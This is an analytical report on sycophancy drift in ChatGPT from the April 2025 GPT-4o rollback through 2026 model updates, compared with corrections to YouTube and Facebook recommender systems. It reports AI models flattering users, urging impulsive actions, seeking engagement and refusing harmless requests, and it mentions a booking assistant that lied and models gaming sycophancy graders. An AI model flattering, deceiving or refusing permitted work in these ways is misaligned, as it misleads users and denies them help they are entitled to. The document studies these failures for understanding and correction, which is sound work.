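No published experiment alternates feedback training with correction over many rounds, but something similar has happened publicly with ChatGPT. OpenAI corrected the best-known case of sycophancy in April 2025 and had changed the default model's behavior more than a dozen times by October 2026. This record has no control group, and most of the measurements come from OpenAI, but it covers 18 months of real use, far more than any laboratory study.

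### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described "subtle changes" meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

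OpenAI watched early usage for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

ChatGPT's sycophancy jumped suddenly within one update, so it is not a clean example of drift that builds up over many rounds. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the retraining-loop equation, the push *d* rose and the correction *u* fell in the same round.

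OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. A made-up example shows how changes that look fine separately can increase agreement when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing answer one unit below a correction, and each of three changes adds 0.4 units in favor of agreement. The model starts at 30% agreement and is trained with k = 1, as in the earlier examples. With the primary signal alone, agreement falls to 14%. With any one of the changes added, it falls to 19%, a difference a developer could easily overlook or accept. With all three, an agreeing answer scores 0.2 units above a correction, and agreement rises to 34%.

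### Why the update got through

The model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results, and it launched the model based on those results. OpenAI has since said this was "the wrong call".

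Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In November 2025, The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to a summary of the investigation by The Decoder, a technology news site, the team responsible for the model's tone did find this version, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management released it anyway because it had won the A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different versions. Users who had HH came back more often.

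If the Times is right, the new reward and the choice between candidate models both mattered, so removing the thumbs ratings from training would have addressed only the reward.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But HH apparently won on return visits, which are a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up. Although returning during a short trial isn't the same as being satisfied a year later, a company that measured satisfaction by return visits might have chosen HH again.

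OpenAI also promised to change its launch process by adding sycophancy tests and blocking launches over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers to try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A smaller incident that June suggests OpenAI's monitoring, at least, could work. The company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, this time because its own automated tools had detected more flagged content. As far as the notes show, the problem wasn't sycophancy.

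### What the rollback restored

The rollback returned ChatGPT to the version from March, according to The Decoder. That version was probably already some way above the target level of sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a report for the Times, describes a wave of puzzling emails that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received in March. The senders reported incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said that it understood them as no person ever had. The emails came before the April update, so it can't have caused them. They are anecdotes and don't show how common such conversations were.

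A later measurement also suggests that a lot of sycophancy remained after the rollback. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared the new model with the most recent GPT-4o, presumably the restored version with its revised system prompt. On a test of sycophancy where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052.

Restoring the old weights also does not change the stored data or the pressure toward flattery from training on user feedback. Users rated flattering answers throughout that weekend, and OpenAI has not said whether it removed those ratings from its training data.

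### A measured fall

OpenAI used training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), researchers took conversations that resembled real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. The company notes that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than this kind of training.

The fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is a reduction of 64%. GPT-5's slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

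These are the best figures available on whether correction works in a deployed assistant, and they are encouraging. The main worry is that OpenAI trained the model on the same kind of score that it reported, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that the grader scores well. The live results make it less likely that GPT-5 had only learned to handle a fixed set of test prompts, but if the same grader scored both sets of answers, any sycophancy it misses would be missing from both results. OpenAI also called the live results preliminary.

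GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the reduction. The scores also don't show how far the model was from its target, because OpenAI has not said what score it considers acceptable, and some of the remaining 0.052 could be grading errors of the kind Pulipaka and colleagues found in another test.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

Many users disliked GPT-5's manner. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored it within days for paying users who missed it. Later that August, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal. In its announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question", but no flattery. It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy,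 but did not publish the results.

In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers where it hadn't before. One complaint doesn't show how common this was. Whether the behavior counts as sycophancy depends on the test. Praising questions regardless of their quality is unearned praise, but a test that measures only accuracy would not detect it if the answers were as accurate as before.

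The complaints of coldness have two possible explanations. The correction may have overshot, as integral correction does when it arrives late, and left the assistant colder than OpenAI wanted. Or GPT-5 may have been close to the target, and people who had spent a year with GPT-4o had become used to something warmer. In the first case OpenAI should ease the correction, and in the second it should keep it in place while users' tastes adjust.

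The published score can't settle this because the test counts only sycophantic answers and doesn't measure coldness. Comparing new users with people who had used GPT-4o heavily would help. If people complained because they had acquired a taste for GPT-4o's style, new users should have complained less. OpenAI does not seem to have published such a comparison. People may also have simply disliked the formal style, whatever they had used before.

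### Back and forth on tone

OpenAI kept adjusting the default model's tone in the months that followed.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 trained against sycophancy | Less agreeable |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 made friendlier after complaints | Warmer |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 "warmer by default" | Warmer |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 made more conversational | Probably warmer |
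| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 made "more measured and grounded" | Cooler |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 gives fewer caveats and less unrequested reassurance | Mixed |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 uses fewer "teaser-style" phrases | Less engagement-seeking |

The directions in the table are interpretations of short product announcements, not measurements. The table would look much the same whether OpenAI was repeatedly overshooting a target or just following complaints as they changed. OpenAI was also changing the models during this period.

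With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made it easier for users to choose a tone. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists new presets, including "Friendly", "Professional" and "Candid", and notes that users had openly rebelled when ChatGPT's personality changed. Presets could reduce some of the pressure to change the default tone, since people who want a warmer assistant can have one without pushing everyone else's in that direction. They also make drift harder to define, because each preset needs its own target and an average across all users may not describe any of them.

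GPT-5.2 drew a new kind of complaint. OpenAI concedes in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the older model could seem preachy, refuse harmless requests and make unwarranted assumptions about people's feelings. When a user asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 began by assuring them that they were not broken. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT the previous October to respond better to people in distress, and this habit may be a side effect, though the company doesn't make that connection.

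OpenAI published GPT-5.3's answer to the same question as an example of improvement. The opening reassurance is gone, but further down the model describes dating in the city as harder for "high-quality people", calls them thoughtful and emotionally deep, and tells the user "You might not be the problem". The answer also mentions that the user is moving to New York, so the model may have known something about the user from earlier conversations. Even so, the compliment is odd in an example chosen to show a less cloying style. One answer can't show how often this happens, but a test for opening phrases would have missed the compliment.

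The March 16 update addressed something closer to engagement-seeking. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's use of phrases that invite the user to continue, such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". In the company's own demonstration two weeks earlier, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 had both ended their answers to a question about baseball by offering another intriguing point. Training that rewards continued conversation would produce such endings, but so might training on example answers written by people who thought it polite to offer further help. OpenAI hasn't said which was the cause.

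### What OpenAI measured afterward

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no sycophancy score, and the August 2026 system card for ChatGPT's default models has no section on sycophancy. Both instead report on emotional reliance, which covers answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. This overlaps with sycophancy but isn't a substitute for it, because a model could encourage users to turn to their friends and still praise a bad business plan.

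In the first results, ChatGPT seems to have improved and then partly slipped back. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short in sensitive conversations. Six weeks later, the warmer GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on prepared tests of emotional reliance, though still better than the August one. Measurements from live use also suggested a decline since October, but with low statistical confidence. The reasoning version of GPT-5.1 also did slightly worse on the prepared tests but clearly improved in live use.

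OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite this slight decline, which it said it was investigating. The release is compatible with OpenAI's promise to treat behavior as a reason to block a launch, because a company can set a limit and release any model that stays within it. But outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-5.1 would have had to be for OpenAI to block it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives a longer series of 2026 scores for several default models. The scores come from one test, in which simulated users try over many turns to draw out bad answers. The table converts the scores into the percentage of each model's messages that broke OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance.

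| Model | Messages that broke the policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 3.5% |

The rate roughly tripled with GPT-5.5, fell back with the first update, and more than tripled again with GPT-5.6. Periodic correction would produce this pattern if each new model launched without the fixes made to its predecessor. A separate test of how models treat teenagers shows a weaker form of this pattern, with failure rates of 7.3% for GPT-5.5 at launch, 5.6% after the May update and 7.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

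This evidence is weak, though. OpenAI did not find either increase on the main test statistically significant, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August card both report no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users. The tests are deliberately hard, so the percentages greatly overstate how often such answers occur in ordinary use. There are also only two rises and one fall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the teenage version of the test.

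Combining system cards cannot extend the series backward either. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test questions change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The software developer Simon Willison has complained that the company gives "vanishingly little detail" about what these benchmarks test, beyond names such as "emotional reliance".

### Other assistants and outside tests

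Anthropic has reported a similar fall in sycophancy. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), a short review of the companies' claims. Like OpenAI, Anthropic measured its own models, but the result suggests that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy between generations, and that OpenAI's result wasn't just due to replacing an unusually sycophantic model.

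Outside tests were less reassuring. In the five-message conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues ran, GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in more than a quarter of cases under standard instructions, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in almost two-thirds. Those conversations put sustained pressure on the models, so the results aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.052. They also don't describe the typical ChatGPT user's experience, because the default chat models since October 2026 have been GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. But they show that a frontier model released more than a year after the correction still gave way quite often when a user kept pushing.

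Users kept complaining. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT's Sycophancy Problem Persists Nearly a Year After OpenAI Promised Fixes* (2026) reports that on March 7, 2026, a post mocking the model's reflexive agreement, titled "You're absolutely right!", reached the front page of Reddit's ChatGPT forum. The joke's popularity shows that people recognized the habit, but not whether it was more or less common than a year before. People may also notice flattery more once they have learned to look for it.

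### Process or incentives

OpenAI treats the sycophancy of April 2025 mainly as a failure of process. It combined changes that it had tested separately, had no test for sycophancy and gave too little weight to its own testers. These problems can be fixed, and some of what happened later supports OpenAI's view. It trained against sycophancy, measured a large reduction and added tests for emotional reliance. In October 2025 it updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out intended behavior, to discourage language that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although some users were strongly attached to it.

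Critics welcomed the company's openness but doubted that better tests would be enough. They argued that user ratings reward whatever users like and that tests catch only the failures someone thought to test for. If crude sycophancy fails the test, training may produce a subtler form that passes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* makes a related argument, that sycophantic models exploit quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers. On this view, OpenAI should stop using raw approval as a reward and use it, at most, to assess models. Some critics also wanted the expert testers to have an outright veto. OpenAI came close to this by committing to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results are good, but it did not specify that the testers' objection alone would be enough.

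The critics also argue that financial pressure gives OpenAI a reason to care how often people return, whichever signals it uses in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and raise billions of dollars. That pressure wouldn't appear in a reward model, but it would affect which candidate model the company releases and how much coldness its managers will tolerate.

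The release notes give the critics some support. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2's reasoning model spends on a standard question because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The company described the change as a balance between speed and quality, but it shows that user preference can directly shape a default that may affect accuracy.

The commercial incentive doesn't always favor flattery. OpenAI credited user feedback for the changes in GPT-5.3, after users objected to a model that was preachy and presumed to know their feelings. Users also complained about the flattery in April 2025, loudly enough that OpenAI withdrew the model within days. Commercial pressure seems to discourage obvious sycophancy but encourage sycophancy that is pleasant and hard to notice. If so, it would keep ChatGPT from repeating April 2025 without bringing it all the way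 to the target.

### The record and the three views

No published measurement shows ChatGPT's sycophancy returning to its April 2025 level, and OpenAI's release notes up to the autumn of 2026 record no comparable public episode. This counts against the strongest form of the view that drift grows, which holds that every correction makes the next episode of flattery worse. If that were true, at least one of the more than a dozen changes to the default model should have caused obvious flattery.

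The large fall in sycophancy with GPT-5 supports the view that a well-designed correction can work, at least for the behavior the developer measures. It doesn't show that the excess reached zero or stayed low. To show that, OpenAI would have had to publish the same score for each later default model.

The score of 0.052, the uneven results on emotional reliance and the continuing complaints are what one would expect if some sycophancy always remained. But one would expect the same from imperfect graders, ordinary variation between models and a user base of hundreds of millions. Without a stated target, nobody outside the company can tell these explanations apart.

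There is less evidence that the drift changed form, though it is more specific. Complaints were first about gushing praise, then about coldness, and later about unrequested reassurance and teasing offers to continue. The reassurance and the offers could each be a new way of earning a good reaction after OpenAI had penalized an old one. However, nobody has published how often either occurred over time, so they may have been there all along but been less noticeable than the flattery.

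New models make all of these readings less certain. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and its successors, and then with GPT-6, but hasn't disclosed how much each release inherited from the one before or how the weight on thumbs ratings has changed since April 2025. A low sycophancy score in 2026 could therefore mean that the correction held under steady pressure from user feedback, that this pressure weakened, or that a new base model was less sycophantic to begin with.

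## What recommender systems show about correction under constant pressure

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each person sees, have a much longer record of correction than ChatGPT. Platforms were training them on clicks and watch time years before chat assistants became popular, and have repeatedly corrected them while keeping engagement as the goal.

A recommender predicts how a person will react to each available item, shows the most promising items first, and learns from the reactions. Unlike an assistant, it ranks existing items, and usually retrains much more often. It also depends on outside producers, such as publishers and video makers, who notice which items succeed and make more like them. A correction can therefore change what producers make as well as what users see.

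### When interest runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens to a person's interest in an item that a recommender keeps showing. In their simplest model,

interest(next) = (1 + k) × interest + b

This is the retraining-loop equation without correction, where b is the push d and k is the negative of the pull-back a. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, which is d/a again. If k is positive, interest reinforces itself. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to about 3 after 12 rounds and 10 after 24, and never stops growing.

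The researchers also simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at a time. Clicking an item shifts the user's interest in it slightly in one direction, and ignoring the item shifts it the same amount the other way. Every recommender they tried drove interests toward extremes, even one that chose items at random, though it did so much more slowly than the others.

In this model, exploration (showing items other than the current favorites) therefore slows the runaway but doesn't prevent it. A little exploration can even speed it up. When the researchers added slight random noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, it came across items that the user could become attached to more quickly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process.

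Fresh items can prevent runaway if the recommender shows each one only a limited number of times. To guarantee this, the supply of items has to grow at least in proportion to time, because otherwise some item must keep coming back. The recommender also has to use the new items. In simulations of 10,000 steps, choosing at random or always trying unseen items first almost completely stopped the runaway, even when the supply grew more slowly than in proportion to time. Thompson sampling, which explored less, needed the faster growth. Recommenders that already knew the user's interests and chose the strongest ones still produced runaway, no matter how quickly new items arrived.

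How much this helps a real platform depends on what counts as an item. Jiang and colleagues let an "item" stand for a whole category. A news feed always has new posts, but if a reader is drawn to outrage in general, each new outrageous post counts as showing the same item again.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a more direct remedy on simulated users whose preferences shift toward whatever they expect the system to offer. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed these users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable, which made the users easier to satisfy.

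The researchers then added two terms to the training goal. One scored each recommendation by the preferences the user had at the start, and the other by the preferences the user would have developed if shown items at random. The table gives total scores over a series of recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
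| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

By the users' original standards, the long-term recommender did slightly more harm than good. The added terms fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. They worked almost as well when the researchers trained the system using a model of users learned only from past choices, which is all a real platform would have.

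It is unsurprising that the last recommender scores well on measures that were part of its training. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulating preferences, and they caution that real users are more complicated and that a system shouldn't simply keep people's tastes from changing. The result is stronger evidence that such a correction is possible than that a company would accept its drawbacks.

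### YouTube's demotion of conspiracy videos

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming the earth is flat. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected the videos that YouTube recommended after the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels, every day from October 2018 to February 2020. A text classifier then estimated which of the recommended videos were conspiratorial. In a test, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

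The share of conspiratorial recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018. It fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June. YouTube reported a similar drop, with watch time from such recommendations down by more than 50% in June and 70% in December.

The trend looks worse when each recommendation is weighted by the views of the video it appeared beside. By this measure, the share had been rising since its low in May 2019 and ended only 40% below its level at the announcement. In the retraining-loop equation, a fixed correction that cancels 40% of the push would also leave the excess 40% lower, at 1.2 instead of 2. But YouTube's share showed no sign of having settled by the end of the study. The announcement also came soon after an unusual peak, so some of the original fall might have happened anyway.

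The sources of the recommendations changed more than the total did. Ten channels accounted for over 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterward. Five other channels, most of which mixed ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The topics also shifted. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommended videos on the three subjects YouTube had named (flat earth, miracle cures and the September 11 attacks) and none promoting conspiracy theories about the coronavirus, but other conspiracy theories were still recommended often.

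They offer three possible reasons for the rebound. Video makers may have worked out how to get around the filter, in which case the drift was changing in response to the correction. YouTube may have replaced human reviewers with a less accurate automated system. Or it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained, which would mean that the correction had weakened. The data aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

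*Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard, 2022) gives some support to the first explanation. YouTube had also cut off advertising income from some conspiracy channels, and 53% of those Ballard observed linked to outside sites where they could earn money. These channels still had a reason to keep making videos, although the figure doesn't show how many turned to outside income because of the cutoff.

The study by Faddoul and colleagues covers only recommendations made without a viewing history, so people who often watched conspiracy videos probably saw more of them. The classifier also relied mainly on viewers' comments, so it may have flagged some ordinary videos because of the audience they attracted, which would exaggerate the rise of the five mixed channels.

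### Facebook's weights

Facebook's best-known problem with angry content began with a correction. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that the company was also motivated by a decline in commenting and posting.

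The new score gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Staff had a little over a month to choose the weights, according to an internal note quoted by the broadcaster KEYT, and relied on user surveys, usage data and their own judgment.

By Facebook's own measures the change worked. People spent less time on the site, as the company had predicted, while comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Producers had noticed which posts scored well. One Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that divisive posts spread widely while the company's other work struggled. An outside report from 2019 found that the change had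 pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns (Nieman Lab, 2021).

Facebook had switched from rewarding watching to rewarding responses, and making people angry is an easy way to get them to respond. Its later corrections included several cuts to the weight of the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs these cuts from internal documents.

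| Date | Weight of an "angry" reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook's final cut to the weight of angry reactions, which set it to zero, came more than a year after its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many such reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Managers had rejected an earlier proposal at the last minute. After the cut, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not change. The published account doesn't include the size of these reductions.

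The problem would have been hard to see in total reaction counts. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions added only about 3% as much to scores as likes did. Their effect was concentrated on a small number of posts, much as harmful behavior in the experiments by Williams and colleagues was limited mostly to a few simulated users.

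Facebook also tried filters that could halve a post's score if its systems classified the post as harmful, which was enough to push most posts far down the feed. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A score of a billion has to be halved about 21 times to fall to 500, so the filter failed on the posts that the main objective promoted most strongly, which stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

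Another correction conflicted directly with the engagement goal. Part of the formula ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this effect for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that the change limited false content. When staff proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but a manager recorded in a memo that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. The company was willing to correct its system only if doing so didn't materially reduce the engagement the system was built to increase. In August 2021, it announced that it was expanding tests of a similar change for political content.

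### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement is the wrong objective, a platform could instead ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two approaches on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they had 806 users rate the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed.

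The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more partisan by 0.24 than those in the chronological feed. Users rated its selection slightly higher overall but liked its political tweets less. Re-ranking the roughly 20 tweets by whether each user wanted to see more like them produced a selection that was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking's.

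Most of the political improvement, however, came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People who answer deliberately may still ask for agreement, so a developer who replaced thumbs-up ratings with a thoughtful survey might keep much of the pressure toward sycophancy. Milli and colleagues could reduce the problem by using hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets, which adds a standard that doesn't come from the individual user. They never showed people the re-ranked feeds, and the results could differ on a full platform, where there are many more tweets to choose from.

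Two more recent experiments put survey answers into live ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how people would answer a question about whether a video matches their interests. Videos with high predicted scores get a modest boost in ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

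In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, used a question about how likely people were to return for similar posts. Over 14 days, reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, while visits per user rose by 0.03%. They say the experiment doesn't establish any longer-run benefit to users.

Companies can easily accept these changes because they also improved engagement. In both cases the survey answers adjusted the existing ranking and did not replace it. The question about returning would also be a poor choice for an assistant, since flattery seems to bring people back too.

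### Filters and changed objectives

A filter demotes or removes some of what a system promotes but leaves the main objective unchanged. In the retraining-loop equation, the filter is part of the correction u, and the push d continues. Changing the objective can reduce d itself.

Suppose d is 1 and a is 0.5, so a filter that removes 1 point per round holds the excess at zero. If producers learn to evade half of the filtering, the excess climbs to 1. Evasion benefits them because the objective still rewards whatever gets past the filter. If the platform stops rewarding the behavior, d is zero and producers gain nothing from evasion. This works only if the new objective doesn't reward the same behavior in another way. Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero but still rewarded angry comments.

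| Correction | Kind | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes conspiracy videos, 2019 | Filter | Large fall, then a partial return | Weighted share rising again within five months |
| Facebook halves the scores of harmful posts | Filter | Failed for the highest scores | Not published |
| Facebook rewards interaction, 2018 | Changed objective | Less passive use, more outrage | Facebook was still adjusting it in 2021 |
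| Facebook stops counting anger, 2020 | Changed objective | Less misinformation, same activity | Weight still zero after 13 months |

The comparison slightly favors changing the objective. For YouTube, outside researchers measured the system's behavior for over a year. For Facebook's angry reaction, the 13 months refer only to the setting, and nobody has published data on whether misinformation stayed down. Hardt's analysis of watch time gives a theoretical reason to expect a lasting effect, since retraining keeps returning the system to whatever the objective steadily rewards.

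A company can also undo a change to the objective. Facebook once gave live videos up to 600 times the weight of ordinary posts. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, it hurriedly restored safety measures it had dropped, including one that capped that weight at 60.

Neither kind of correction necessarily reverses a system's earlier effects on its users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. There was no comparable effect when users already on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one.

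Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. People had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and seven weeks may be too short to see a slow reversal. Still, the result fits the model with adapting users, in which people can keep a taste they acquired through exposure after that exposure ends.

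### What does not carry over to assistants

No publishers or political parties compete for an assistant's attention score, so one source of adaptation is missing. But training can produce some of the same adaptation. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, for example, the booking assistant switched from lying to steering people away. The five channels that rose on YouTube are a similar case, but human producers found that gap or already occupied it, and their speed doesn't indicate how fast a model would find one.

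The remedy of fresh items doesn't carry over to assistants either. Every answer an assistant writes is already new, and any answer can give users the agreement they want. Developers therefore can't remove flattery the way YouTube removed ten channels.

Facebook could stop rewarding anger because its users had marked it with a separate "angry" reaction. A thumbs-up on an AI's answer may mean that the answer was useful, flattering or both. To remove only the reward for flattery, a developer first has to detect it, and sycophancy tests make errors. Giving thumbs-up ratings no weight is simpler, but it also removes the reward for useful answers, which makes it closer to ignoring Facebook's "likes" than its "angry" reactions.

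Assistants are in one respect easier to correct than recommender systems. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while a platform that restores an old ranking formula still has the posts, followed accounts and producer habits that the newer formula encouraged. This advantage shrinks as assistants gain memory, because stored conversations and preferences could preserve some of a withdrawn model's influence, as the list of followed accounts did on X.
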